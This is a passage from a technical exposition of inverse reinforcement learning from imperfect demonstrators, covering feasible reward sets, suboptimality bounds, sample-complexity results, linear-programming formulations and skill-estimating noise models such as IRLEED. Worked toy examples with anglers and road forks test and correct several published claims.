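The third situation is a weaker demonstrator whose policy is close to the optimal one. If the absolute differences between their action probabilities add up to at most c in every state, the stated bound is c/(1 − γ), but this formula is wrong. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and stays in the same state, while the other gives no reward and ends all future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal demonstrator has an expected return of 10. A demonstrator who takes the second action a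 tenth of the time has an expected return of 0.9/0.19 = 4.74, so its gap is 5.26. But c is 0.2, so the formula gives a bound of 2, which would exclude the true reward. The error arises because the proof doesn't account for different actions leading to different next states.

A corrected formula, c/(2(1 − γ)²), gives 10 in this example, but a bound computed from the two policies alone can't help infer the reward. It holds under every reward that makes the first policy optimal, so it excludes none of them. A useful bound requires outside knowledge, such as how well the demonstrator performs or how it plans. The error does not affect the main theorems, which take the bounds as given.

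The same mathematics covers a demonstrator known to fall short by at least some positive amount. Knowing such a minimum rules out the constant reward. But the minimum must hold from every starting state, and the dawdler loses nothing when he starts at the lake, so no positive minimum applies to him. If the analyst knows the exact shortfall and it is the same from every state, the expected penalty in each state must be (1 − γ)ξ. For a deterministic demonstrator, this fixes the penalty for each action it takes that the optimal demonstrator avoids. It also means that no reward is feasible if the two demonstrators agree in even a single state.

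### What the estimate costs in data

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the policies and transition probabilities exactly, but in practice they have to be estimated. In their 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues proposed a test of how accurate the estimated set of rewards is. An algorithm passes if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most η at every state and action, and vice versa. This test is stricter than those in earlier work, which compared the sets only through a chosen pair of rewards.

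The analyst is assumed to have a simulator. Each call specifies a state and an action, and returns a random next state together with one action from each demonstrator in the specified state. For S states and A actions, Poiani and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm that passes needs at least on the order of

S A (log(1/δ) + S) / (η² (1 − γ)²)

calls, even if the only demonstrator is the optimal one. This extends a result that Metelli and colleagues had proved for tasks of fixed length.

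The factor SA appears because the analyst has to learn where each action leads from each state. Halving the permitted error η quadruples the number of calls, as is usual when estimating averages. An error in the transition probabilities can affect all future rewards, which total up to 1/(1 − γ), and the number of calls also grows with the square of this factor. The logarithm reflects the extra calls needed for greater confidence. The additional S appears because the estimate must be accurate for every possible reward at once, so the analyst has to learn the full distribution over next states.

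These results apply to rewards that may depend on both state and action. If the reward may depend only on the state, as in the inequalities of Ng and Russell, more data may not bring the estimated set close to the true one. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which the demonstrator's action leads to a state s₊ slightly more than half the time and to s₋ otherwise, while the alternative leads to each half the time. The demonstrator's choice implies that s₊ is at least as good as s₋. If the estimated probability of reaching s₊ is even slightly below one half, the implication is reversed. When the reward can also depend on the action, a small adjustment to the reward for the chosen action compensates for the error.

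Weaker demonstrators don't reduce this cost, and they add a further one. Let π_min be the smallest positive probability with which any of them takes any action, and let q be the largest ξ_i divided by π_min. Poiani and colleagues show that there are problems with q below 1 that require at least on the order of

q² S log(1/δ) / (η² π_min)

calls.

The analyst needs to know how often a weaker demonstrator takes each action, unlike an optimal one, because the limit on a penalty has the form ξ/π. If the analyst observes n choices in a state, the typical error in estimating a small probability π is about √(π/n), which shifts the limit by about ξ/π² times that error. To keep the shift below η, n must be at least about ξ²/(π³η²), which is the expression above for a single state without the logarithm. With ξ fixed, halving the smallest probability therefore multiplies the number of choices needed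 by eight. The proof uses a problem in which the weaker demonstrator occasionally takes an avoided action, and the analyst must detect which of many states make it do so slightly more often.

Poiani and colleagues emphasise that the second expression can be much larger than the first, but this requires very rare actions, at least in the range their proof covers. With ten states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the second exceeds the first only if π_min is below about one in a thousand, ignoring the constants omitted from both. Since q is below 1, the demonstrator's bound must be smaller still. The second expression matters more when the analyst already knows the transition probabilities, because most of the first then disappears.

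### Sampling every state equally

The algorithm that Poiani and colleagues analyse is simple. It makes the same number of calls for every state and action, counts the next states and the demonstrators' choices, and inserts the resulting frequencies into the constraints. Apart from logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of calls is the larger of

q₁² S log(1/δ) / (η² π_min) and q₂² S A (S + log(1/δ)) / (η² (1 − γ)²),

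where q₁ is the smaller of q and 1/(1 − γ), and q₂ is the larger of q₁ and 1.

When every bound ξ_i is no larger than π_min, q₂ equals 1 and the guarantee matches the lower bounds, so no other algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. A deterministic demonstrator with a bound of 1 meets this condition. If the demonstrator instead takes the avoided action a tenth of the time, with the same bound, q₂ is 10 and the second expression becomes a hundred times as large. But this demonstrator excluded nothing in the table, so the analyst could leave it out. Poiani and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or a sharper proof would close the gap between the guarantee and the lower bounds.

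The analyst must know π_min in advance to choose the number of calls. One demonstrator's rarest action determines π_min, even if the optimal demonstrator also takes that action and it therefore carries no penalty. The January 2024 preprint, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, has the same main theorems but a different formula for π_min, which uses each demonstrator's largest action probability instead of its smallest. This is probably a misprint, because the text describes π_min as the minimum probability. For a demonstrator who takes one action 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, the preprint's formula would give 0.9 instead of 0.1 and, for a fixed bound, understate the second cost by a factor of 729.

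The number of calls also understates the work, since each call collects an action from every demonstrator. If the analyst can question the demonstrators separately, the second lower bound applies to each of them, so the total number of questions grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators. At the racing company, every trainee would have to show repeatedly what they do in every situation, including ones they would rarely get into. Poiani and colleagues leave learning from existing recordings to future work. Large state spaces are another obstacle, and Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) write in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating feasible reward sets could handle them.

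The conference version also reports a small experiment on a forest-management problem with ten states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Poiani and colleagues ran policy iteration, an algorithm that improves a policy step by step, and used the intermediate policies as weaker demonstrators. For many state-action pairs, the limit on the penalty fell well below 10. They then estimated the limits from samples in 20 runs, with η and δ both set to 0.1, and obtained almost the same values.

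This was an easy case. Policy iteration normally produces deterministic policies, so one observation in each state shows what a demonstrator does there, and π_min is 1. Poiani and colleagues also set the bounds to the exact gaps, which they calculated from the true reward that an analyst would be trying to infer.

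## Several imperfect demonstrators and no optimal one

In the analysis by Poiani and colleagues, the optimal demonstrator shows the analyst which actions carry no penalty. A racing company that employs only test drivers and trainees lacks this information, because any of its drivers' actions might be a mistake. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues study this situation in a May 2026 preprint. They assume the demonstrators' occupancy measures are known and ask how close an analyst can get, using the suboptimality bounds alone, to what an optimal demonstrator would have revealed.

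### From bounds to a linear program

The test for a candidate reward, max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k, contains a maximum over all policies, so writing it out in full takes one inequality for every deterministic policy. A grid of 400 cells with five actions has 5^400 such policies, a number with 280 digits. Linear programming duality replaces these inequalities with a short list of equivalent ones.

Give each state s a number v(s) such that, for every action a,

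v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Now multiply each inequality by d(s,a), for any policy's occupancy measure d, and add them all up. The visits to a state consist of those that start there and the discounted visits that arrive from other states, so the terms in v cancel except at the start. With μ(s) for the probability of starting in s, this leaves

(1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s) v(s) ≥ r·d.

The left-hand side is therefore a ceiling on what any policy can earn, and it equals the best achievable return when v is the optimal value function. A reward belongs to the feasible reward set exactly when some v satisfies the inequalities above and also

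(1 − γ) Σ_s μ(s) v(s) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

For the angler who starts in the car park, the lowest possible v is 4 there and 5 at the lake. The ceiling is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and the dawdler's 0.75 is 0.05 below it, within his bound of 0.1. Choosing 4.5 for the car park would raise the ceiling to 0.9 and make the dawdler seem to violate his bound. The reward would still pass, because it needs only one v that works.

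All the demonstrators can share a single v because the maximum achievable return depends only on the reward and the environment, which are the same for all of them. Only the term r·d_k differs, so each additional demonstrator adds one inequality and no unknowns. Different starting points would not require a second v, since the optimal value function is the lowest possible v in every state at once. Demonstrators with different cars or discount factors would each need their own v.

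All the constraints are linear in r and v together, so a standard solver can handle them. For the grid, it must find 2,000 rewards and 400 values. If v is optimal, the amount by which v(s) exceeds the right-hand side of its inequality is the penalty ζ(s,a) from the previous section. An optimal demonstrator would fix some of these penalties at zero, whereas the bounds limit only their sums weighted by d_k.

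### When another demonstrator narrows the set

Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible reward set can only shrink or stay the same. If the new bound is false, it may exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the bounds exclude no reward in a target set, which contains some or all of the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. The assumption gets stronger as the target set grows. If the set contains only the true reward, Ben's bound of 0.4 satisfies the assumption. If it includes every reward that favours the jetty, the bound must be at least 0.8, because Ben would lose that much if the jetty's advantage were 1.

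Adding a demonstrator shrinks the set of possible rewards if and only if the demonstrator's bound is below their largest gap under any reward still in the set. After Anna, the jetty's advantage D could be as high as 1, which would make Ben's gap 0.8. His bound of 0.4 is lower, so he narrows the set. Adding an angler who tosses a coin each morning would not narrow it further. With D now between −0.11 and 0.5, his gap is at most 0.25, which is also his true gap, so any true bound is at least 0.25 and excludes no remaining reward.

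This condition is exact but hard to check in large problems, because finding the largest gap again means comparing all the policies. Kim and colleagues therefore add a simpler condition that is sufficient on its own. Let α be the share of discounted time that the new demonstrator spends on state-action pairs that nobody has visited before, and let n be the number of pairs that the others have visited. The set strictly shrinks if

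ε_new < α / n.

The proof uses a single reward, equal to 1/n on each pair the earlier demonstrators visit and zero elsewhere. Those demonstrators all receive the maximum of 1/n, so this reward is in the set whatever their bounds are. The new demonstrator spends a share α of its time on other pairs, where it receives nothing, so its gap is α/n. If its bound is below α/n, this reward is no longer in the set.

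If all the earlier anglers had fished only from the jetty, n would be 1 and Ben's α would be 0.8, so his bound of 0.4 would meet the condition. The threshold falls quickly in larger problems. With 20 visited pairs and a newcomer who spends half his time on new ones, it is 0.025. Kim and colleagues test their method on a 400-cell grid where a demonstrator may start in any cell. The first demonstrator therefore visits about 400 pairs, and the threshold for the next one is at most 0.0025. They declare bounds of 0.1, forty times that maximum.

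They attribute the small threshold to their scale, on which all the rewards sum to one and the average reward in such a grid is 0.0005. But a reward concentrated on a single goal still produces large gaps on this scale, so truthful bounds will often be far above the threshold. Even then, the set may shrink. For example, Ben visits only spots that Anna has already tried, so his α is zero, yet his bound removes almost half of her interval.

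### What recovery means

Kim and colleagues measure success by the largest suboptimality gap that the truly optimal policy, with occupancy measure d*, has under any reward in the feasible set. If this gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every reward in the set, and the bounds have recovered as much as they can.

Recovery in this sense guarantees only that the optimal policy does not perform poorly under any reward left in the set. It does not identify the true reward. The set always includes the constant reward, and an agent trained on that reward could learn any behaviour. For optimisation to return only the optimal policy's actions, the analyst must also choose a reward away from the edges of the set, because other policies tie with the optimal one at the edges.

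The first of two theorems covers demonstrators who come close to optimal behaviour. Take any weighted average d of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, and let ε be the same average of their bounds. The worst gap is then at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the absolute differences over all pairs. The argument is short. Because the gap is linear in the occupancy measure, the averaged behaviour has a gap of at most ε under every surviving reward. Since no reward exceeds 1, replacing d with d* changes the return by no more than the distance between them.

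Anna's occupancy measure is (0.9, 0.1) and the optimal one is (1, 0), so the distance is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.3. The actual worst gap is 0.11, at the lower end of her interval. Because both occupancy measures sum to one and rewards lie between 0 and 1, half the distance is enough, which tightens the guarantee to 0.2. The many bad demonstrators who mislead the MaxEnt estimator do no harm here, because the analyst can give Anna all the weight.

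However, averaging demonstrators does not cancel their mistakes. If one driver brakes too late and another too early, their average makes each mistake some of the time, while the optimal policy makes neither. The theorem therefore gives a small number only if at least one demonstrator rarely makes mistakes.

### A coverage theorem whose condition rarely holds

The second theorem is more ambitious, because it is meant to work when every demonstrator is poor, provided that together they cover enough ground. It guarantees a worst gap of at most δ under the following condition. For every reward r under which the optimal policy's gap exceeds δ, there must be a demonstrator k and a reference reward r′ such that the optimal policy is optimal under r′,

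(r − r′)·(d* − d_k) > 0,

and the gap of demonstrator k under r′ lies between ε_k − δ and ε_k.

Demonstrator k's shortfall under r′ is close to its bound, ε_k. The inequality requires the policy that is optimal under r′ to lead k by more under r than under r′. That policy also falls short of the best policy under r by more than δ, so k's total shortfall under r exceeds ε_k. The bound therefore excludes r, and the proof is correct.

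The problem is that for some rewards r, no choice of k and r′ satisfies the inequality. Because d* is optimal under r′, the gap r′·(d* − d_k) between the optimal policy and demonstrator k cannot be negative. The inequality therefore requires r·(d* − d_k) to be positive, so the optimal policy must get more reward than demonstrator k under r. But if r is positive at a single state-action pair that the optimal policy avoids, and zero everywhere else, the optimal policy gets zero reward and every demonstrator gets at least zero.

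The theorem can then apply only when δ is large enough that such rewards don't have to be ruled out. For each pair that the optimal policy avoids, δ must be at least the largest occupancy that any policy can reach there. In the lake example, an angler can spend every morning in the reeds, so δ must be at least 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in this example, because no gap can exceed 1.

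The same happens at the more realistic scale of the 400-cell grid. One action does nothing in most cells, and the optimal policy avoids it there. An agent can walk to a cell near the centre and repeat that action forever. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a random starting cell, it would spend about 0.61 of its discounted time repeating the action, so δ must be at least 0.61. Kim and colleagues say that the theorem predicts the small gaps they measured on this grid, but a guarantee of 0.61 or more cannot explain them.

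This checks only the preprint's wording, and a revised condition might avoid the problem. Demonstrator k's bound excludes a reward given only on one pair whenever the highest reachable occupancy of that pair exceeds the demonstrator's own by more than ε_k. For example, Anna's bound of 0.1 excludes the reward given only in the reeds, because the highest reachable occupancy there is 1 and hers is 0.1. But without a workable condition, there is no general guarantee that poor demonstrators with wide coverage are enough.

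### Two forks and three drivers

A small example shows why coverage may not be enough. A driver repeatedly meets one of two forks, each with probability one half regardless of earlier choices. At each fork, the good road gives a reward of 0.45 and the bad road 0.05, so the four rewards sum to one. The best policy averages 0.45. Cara always takes the good road at the first fork and the bad road at the second, and Dan does the reverse. They each average 0.25, so each has a gap of 0.2 from the best policy, which is also the declared bound.

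Cara and Dan have together tried every road, and their bounds are exact. Yet a reward with good and bad swapped at both forks also satisfies the bounds. Under the true reward, Cara is right at the first fork and wrong at the second, while Dan is wrong at the first and right at the second. The swapped reward exchanges their roles, and because their bounds are equal, both bounds still hold. The policy that is optimal under the true reward loses 0.4 under the swapped one, out of a largest possible loss of 0.5.

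The same problem arises when one fork matters more than the other. Suppose the good road is better by 0.6 at the first fork and by 0.2 at the second. Cara's gap is then 0.1 and Dan's is 0.3. These bounds exclude the exact swap, but they allow a reward that prefers the bad road by 0.2 at the first fork and by 0.6 at the second. The optimal policy for that reward again loses 0.4.

In the earlier example with equal forks, another demonstrator, Eve, takes the good road 70 per cent of the time at each fork. Her gap is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and her bound is the same.

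| Driver | Bound | Gap, true reward | Gap, good and bad swapped | Gap, constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara, right at the first fork | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dan, right at the second fork | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Eve, right 70 per cent of the time at both | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Optimal driver, not observed | none | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Eve's bound rules out the swapped reward, since under it she would be wrong 70 per cent of the time and lose 0.28. Any bound below 0.28 would rule it out, so hers doesn't need to be exact. The optimal policy's worst gap falls from 0.4 to 0.12/0.7, or about 0.17. The distance-based guarantee for the three drivers is 0.72, which is above the largest possible loss.

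Eve helps, even though she adds no coverage, because she is right more often than wrong at both forks and the analyst has a bound that reflects this. Cara and Dan still help because they cap the good road's advantage at 0.4 at each fork. With Eve's bound alone, the advantage could be as high as 0.8 at one of them. Anna and Ben complemented each other in the same way at the lake.

### Picking one reward from the set

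Training an agent requires a single reward, but a linear program with no objective may return a constant reward. The forks were a harder test than the lake for the extra constraints and the selection rule of Kim and colleagues.

One constraint concerns pairs that no demonstrator has tried. It requires v(s) to exceed r(s,a) plus the discounted value of what follows by at least a fixed margin on those pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that a policy which spends a share m of its time on untried pairs then has a gap of at least

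margin × m − the smallest bound.

Suppose the lake also had a pier where neither Anna nor Ben ever fished. With a margin of 0.3 and Anna's bound of 0.1, fishing only from the pier is at least 0.2 worse than the best policy under every remaining reward, though the only evidence for this is that two imperfect anglers did not fish there.

The margin must also be larger than the smallest bound to rule out even the constant reward. With a margin of 0.1 or less, the constant reward still passes, because one can raise v by the same amount in every state until the ceiling is 0.1 above what everyone earns. This creates the required margin on every pair, and Anna's and Ben's bounds allow a gap of that size. With an optimal demonstrator, the smallest bound would be zero, so any positive margin would be enough.

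Knowing how much one demonstrator outperforms another is more informative. Eve earns 0.33, which is 0.08 more than Cara or Dan. From these two differences, the analyst can infer that the good road's advantages at the two forks add up to at least 0.8. Cara's and Dan's bounds cap each advantage at 0.4, so both must be exactly 0.4. Together, these values determine everything about the reward that matters for choosing a road. Comparing Cara with Dan would add nothing, because they earn the same as each other under both the true and the swapped reward.

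Such differences also add up along a chain of comparisons. If one driver beats a second by 0.1 and the second beats a third by 0.2, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.3 under every remaining reward, which excludes the constant reward.

The selection rule picks the reward that maximises the average demonstrator's lead over a baseline policy. With only Cara and Dan, the average demonstrator takes each road half the time, as a random baseline does. Every reward then scores zero, and the solver may return the true reward, the swapped one or the constant one. Adding Eve raises the average share of good roads to 57 per cent. The rule now selects the largest advantages the bounds allow, 0.4 at each fork. As at the lake, it finds the true values because the bounds are exact. Looser bounds would make it exaggerate the advantages, though here it would still choose the right roads.

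Maximising a linear objective pushes the solution to a corner of the set. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use the centre instead. They want a policy for a new environment, where different rewards that explain the same behaviour may call for different actions. They minimise the gap between the policy's return and the best achievable return, averaged over the candidate rewards, because picking an arbitrary reward is optimistic and preparing for the worst one can be overly cautious and hard to compute. The policy cannot affect the best achievable return, and its own return is linear in the reward, so minimising the average gap is the same as planning with the average reward, or centroid.

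Averaging over rewards requires a choice of weights. Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards in a cube equally favours some policies, because they are optimal for a larger part of the cube than others. They replace the cube with limits on the values and advantages that a reward produces, chosen so that every deterministic policy is optimal for the same volume of rewards. For a single optimal demonstrator with a deterministic policy, the centroid after rescaling is then 1 for the action taken and 0 for all others in each state that the demonstrator visits. For an entropy-regularised demonstrator, it is the logarithm of the probability of each action.

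These centroids mostly reward repeating the demonstrator's actions. In the original environment, planning with them is also optimal for the true reward if the assumed model of behaviour is right. In other environments, they may reward those actions even when the actions no longer serve their purpose. The angler's centroid gives a reward of 1 for walking and 1 for staying at the lake, so after the path floods it rewards each futile walk as much as fishing. Lazzati and Metelli likewise found, in simulations on a grid where the arrow actions move the agent the opposite way, that their policies tended to repeat the demonstrated actions.

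The closed forms require one demonstrator and a known rule linking reward to behaviour, so they do not apply to an intersection of suboptimality bounds. The average of the rewards in the set can still be computed numerically, and it belongs to the set because the set is convex. If every reward gets equal weight, this average is the centroid. With only Cara and Dan, each reward in the set has a mirror image, so the centroid is the constant reward. This fairly summarises what the two drivers reveal, but it is useless for choosing a road. With Eve added, the centroid gives the good road an advantage of about 0.05 at each fork. That is an eighth of the true advantage, but a driver here needs only the right sign to choose correctly.

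### Learning from recordings

The linear program requires the transition probabilities and one unknown for every state and every state-action pair, so it is impractical for large problems. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues replace the list of rewards r and the list of values v with one neural network each, and train both on recorded trajectories without further access to the environment. They estimate each occupancy measure by counting the visits to each pair, discounting later visits and averaging over the trajectories.

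The constraints become penalties in a function that training minimises:

−r·(d̄ − d_base) + λ₁ × (average squared excess over the bounds) + λ₂ × (average squared violation of the inequalities for v).

Here d̄ is the average demonstrator's occupancy measure and d_base is the baseline's. Only demonstrators that violate their bounds add to the penalty.

A penalty allows small violations when they improve the first term. For Anna and Ben with a random baseline, λ₁ = 1 and the inequalities for v enforced exactly, the solution is D = 0.58 instead of 0.5. Ben's gap is then 0.46, above his bound of 0.4. Raising λ₁ to 10 lowers D to 0.51. A penalized solution may therefore lie outside the feasible reward set, in which case the theorems about that set don't apply to it exactly.

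The network's rewards are also scaled differently from the linear program's. Each lies between 0 and 1, but they do not have to sum to one over all pairs. Returns can therefore be much larger in a problem with thousands of pairs, which makes a bound of 0.1 stricter.

Training also checks the inequalities for v only on recorded transitions. If nobody has tried an action, a high reward for it does not raise v or affect the demonstrators' estimated gaps. The reward network may therefore give such an action a high reward without penalty, and an agent trained on the reward could seek it out. Another error arises when transitions are random and each state-action pair appears only once in the data. The algorithm then compares v(s) with the value of one sampled next state instead of the average, so an unusually good outcome looks like a violation even if the inequality holds on average.

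Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also offer a version that learns the penalties ζ directly, as a single network with the sign reversed. A demonstrator's gap is then the occupancy-weighted sum of the penalties, and the algorithm needs neither r nor v. They use this version for their language-model experiment because it takes less computation. When the bounds are unknown, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data.

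All of this treats the estimated occupancy measures as exact. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations*, an earlier paper from 2024, addresses estimation error for a single demonstrator. Kim, Zhang and colleagues found that inserting estimates into the linear program can make the demonstrator's own behaviour infeasible, because in a finite sample the estimated flow into a state need not match the flow out of it. They relax the equality constraints on these flows to inequalities, which keeps the estimated set convex and easy to search.

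Under a condition on how well the data cover the state-action pairs, they prove that every reward in the estimated set leaves the demonstrator with a gap of at most about

√(S A / N),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and N the number of trajectories, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the grid's 2,000 pairs, a gap of 0.1 would take about 200,000 trajectories. With the 100 trajectories per demonstrator that the 2026 grid test uses, the expression is 4.5, which guarantees nothing.

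The guarantee is hard to meet because it must hold for every reward at once. For one fixed reward between 0 and 1, the demonstrator's average return over 100 trajectories has a typical error of at most 0.05. But a program that searches over thousands of rewards can find one for which small errors in many pairs add up. Cutting the recordings short adds another error. With a discount factor of 0.95, a trajectory that stops after 40 steps omits about 13 per cent of the discounted future. If the demonstrator would earn most of the reward after that point, the omission alone can look like a shortfall larger than a bound of 0.1.

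Setting a bound exactly at a demonstrator's true gap is therefore risky when data are limited. Suppose the analyst observes 100 of Eve's choices and sets the bound at her true gap of 0.12. If she takes the bad road more than 30 times, as she does in almost half of such samples, her observed gap is too large and the bound excludes the true reward. A bound of 0.16 allows up to 40 bad-road choices, which Eve exceeds in only about one sample in a hundred. This bound still excludes the swapped reward, but the optimal policy's worst gap rises from 0.17 to 0.23 if she takes the good road in 70 per cent of the sample, her true rate.

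## Noise models that estimate each demonstrator's skill

A suboptimality bound has to come from outside the demonstrations. Some noise models instead give each demonstrator a skill parameter and estimate it from the demonstrations, together with the reward. Early noise models had no separate parameter for each demonstrator. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, combines a prior over rewards with a Boltzmann likelihood that uses one inverse temperature for all the data. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues (2008) in effect sets the inverse temperature to 1.

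Beliaev and Pedarsani show that when the maximum-entropy method treats all demonstrators alike and each supplies the same amount of data, the fitted policy earns exactly the average demonstrator's return. For Anna and Ben at the lake, the method gives a jetty advantage of D = 0.20 and a policy that picks the jetty on 55 per cent of mornings, which is their average. This limit applies only to the noisy policy in the model, so an agent that maximises the fitted reward fishes from the jetty every morning and does better than either of them. The greater danger is that the estimate of D has the wrong sign, as with the ten anglers in the reeds.

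### How IRLEED fits reward and skill together

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, gives demonstrator i two parameters of its own. The precision β_i is its inverse temperature, and the bias b_i is the difference between the reward it pursues and the shared reward. If the shared reward is a weighted sum of features f with weights θ, the demonstrator acts as if the weights were θ + b_i:

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s,a)),

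where Q_i is the entropy-regularised value under the reward (θ + b_i)·f. A demonstrator with a low β_i is erratic, while one with a large b_i may be perfectly consistent in pursuing the wrong thing.

Let g_i be the demonstrator's observed feature totals minus the totals the model predicts. The slopes of the log-likelihood are then

- for the shared weights θ: Σ_i β_i g_i
- for the bias b_i: β_i g_i
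- for the precision β_i: (θ + b_i)·g_i

The gradients follow from the chain rule. The demonstrator's predicted behaviour depends only on the product u_i = β_i(θ + b_i), and the slope with respect to u_i is g_i, as in the ordinary maximum-entropy method. A small change in θ changes u_i by β_i times as much. The reward estimate therefore gives more weight to precise demonstrators, because their predicted behaviour is more sensitive to changes in the reward.

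The slope for β_i depends on how the demonstrator's return compares with the return the model predicts, both measured by the reward the demonstrator seems to pursue. β_i rises if the demonstrator earns more than predicted and falls if it earns less. When D is positive and Ben has no bias term, the model always predicts that he picks the jetty more often than he does, so his β falls to zero.

The algorithm alternates between computing each demonstrator's policy from the current parameters and adjusting the parameters along these slopes. In their grid-world experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani ran two iterations, each time letting θ converge before updating the precisions and biases.

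### What separates skill from preference

The likelihood alone cannot separate the shared reward from the biases. For any θ and any positive β_i, setting b_i = u_i/β_i − θ leaves the demonstrator's predicted behaviour unchanged, so every shared reward fits equally well with suitable biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the model could even learn a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each demonstrator.

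To prevent this, IRLEED penalizes the squared biases when neural networks represent the rewards. If the precisions are fixed and the model fits the data exactly, the penalty is smallest when the shared reward is the average of the rewards that the demonstrators seem to pursue. IRLEED therefore relies on the biases cancelling out. If all the drivers brake too late, for example, late braking becomes part of the shared reward.

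The penalty does not fix the scale of the reward either. Multiplying every β_i by ten and dividing θ and all the biases by ten leaves the behaviour unchanged but makes the penalty a hundred times smaller. The result therefore also depends on the starting values and on how fast each parameter changes during training. For the simulated control tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani multiplied the output of the bias networks by 0.01 and trained them at a tenth of the usual learning rate. For Atari games, they held the biases and precisions fixed for the first 300,000 of a million training steps. These choices build in the assumption that the demonstrators mostly want the same thing.

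### The experiments

The grid world has one reward parameter per cell. Beliaev and Pedarsani used their own noise model to simulate five demonstrators with 40 trajectories each. They tested 121 combinations of typical precision and typical bias, 100 times each. On average, IRLEED's policy performed 30.3 per cent better than the maximum-entropy method's. The improvement was greatest when demonstrators were precise but heavily biased. In one example, the demonstrators visited one corner too often. The maximum-entropy method assigned that corner too much reward, and IRLEED largely corrected the error. The biases were drawn independently with a mean of zero, so they tended to cancel out, as IRLEED requires.

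Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, and Lunar Lander have more complex states. For each setting, three simulated demonstrators chose actions using a trained value function with added bias, randomness or both. The two comparison methods were IQ and ILEED. IQ is a maximum-entropy algorithm that treats all the data alike. ILEED, a predecessor of IRLEED, estimates skill but has no bias term and ignores how actions affect later states. The table shows returns relative to the best demonstrator in each dataset, averaged over 30 runs. "Online" algorithms could try actions in the environment during training.

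| Task and demonstrators | Average demonstrator | IQ, online | IRLEED, online | ILEED, offline | IQ, offline | IRLEED, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, biased and erratic | 0.58 | 0.97 | 1.55 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Cartpole, biased only | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Lunar Lander, biased and erratic | 0.46 | 0.68 | 1.28 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Lunar Lander, biased only | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |

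IRLEED beat the best demonstrator in every row, although the best demonstrators were sometimes poor. In the first row, the best demonstrator scored 260 and online IRLEED scored about 400, compared with 500 for the best demonstrator in the clean dataset. IQ also did much better than the average demonstrator in every row, so methods that pool the data can beat the average.

The Atari experiment combined recordings of a trained policy and of skilled human players. On this data, IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ. The improvement had little to do with skill, since the human players outscored the trained policy in both games. However, their recordings came from web browsers and differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, and every method did badly when it learned from them alone. IRLEED's extra parameters seem to have helped it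 learn despite this mismatch, though its scores were well below the trained policy's averages of 1,285 and 14,760.

In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the data came from three policies with returns of 3,457, 2,121 and 216. IRLEED outperformed IQ when both were trained on the mixture, but it did worse than either method trained on the best policy's data alone. Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in the grid world, so the other results show that IRLEED can produce better policies, but not whether it infers better rewards.

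### Skill as a share of optimal behaviour

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inverse temperature β with a proportion. It treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture of optimal and suboptimal behaviour, and the demonstrator's skill α_i is the share that is optimal. In the lake example, Anna's skill is 0.9, Ben's is 0.2, and a demonstrator who always picks the reeds has a skill of zero. Unlike a non-negative β, a low α_i can describe someone who is reliably wrong.

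The method of Pan and colleagues learns from the differences between demonstrators. It trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each state-action pair, then uses the current skill estimates to convert these predictions into the probability that each pair came from the optimal policy. It sets each demonstrator's skill to the share of their pairs with a probability above one half, and repeats both steps. The labels "optimal" and "suboptimal" could still be swapped, so an expert labels a few pairs. Pan and colleagues say that one is enough. The expert's answer would settle which label is which even if most demonstrators made the same poor choice.

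This works only if all demonstrators share the same optimal and suboptimal behaviours and differ only in how often they follow each. Cara and Dan violate that assumption because each takes the right road at a different fork. The mixture that fits them best would treat Cara's behaviour as optimal and Dan's as suboptimal, or the reverse. No query could correct this, because neither behaviour is optimal.

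On simulated robot-control tasks, Pan and colleagues report better results than existing methods even when every demonstrator's skill was between 0.05 and 0.15. The score measures how typical a pair is of optimal behaviour, rather than estimating the reward, and an agent trained to maximise a transformed version of it may repeat a few highly rated pairs. Pan and colleagues guarantee recovery of the optimal policy only under additional conditions.

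### What the frequency of mistakes reveals

A correct noise model provides information that a bound cannot, because the frequency of a mistake reveals its cost. If Anna picks the jetty on 90 of 100 mornings and her β is known to be 5, the estimate of D is 0.44 with a standard error of

1 / (β √(n p(1 − p))) = 1 / (5 × √(100 × 0.09)) ≈ 0.07.

After 10,000 mornings, the standard error is 0.007. The interval from her bound is still [−0.11, 1], however long anyone watches her.

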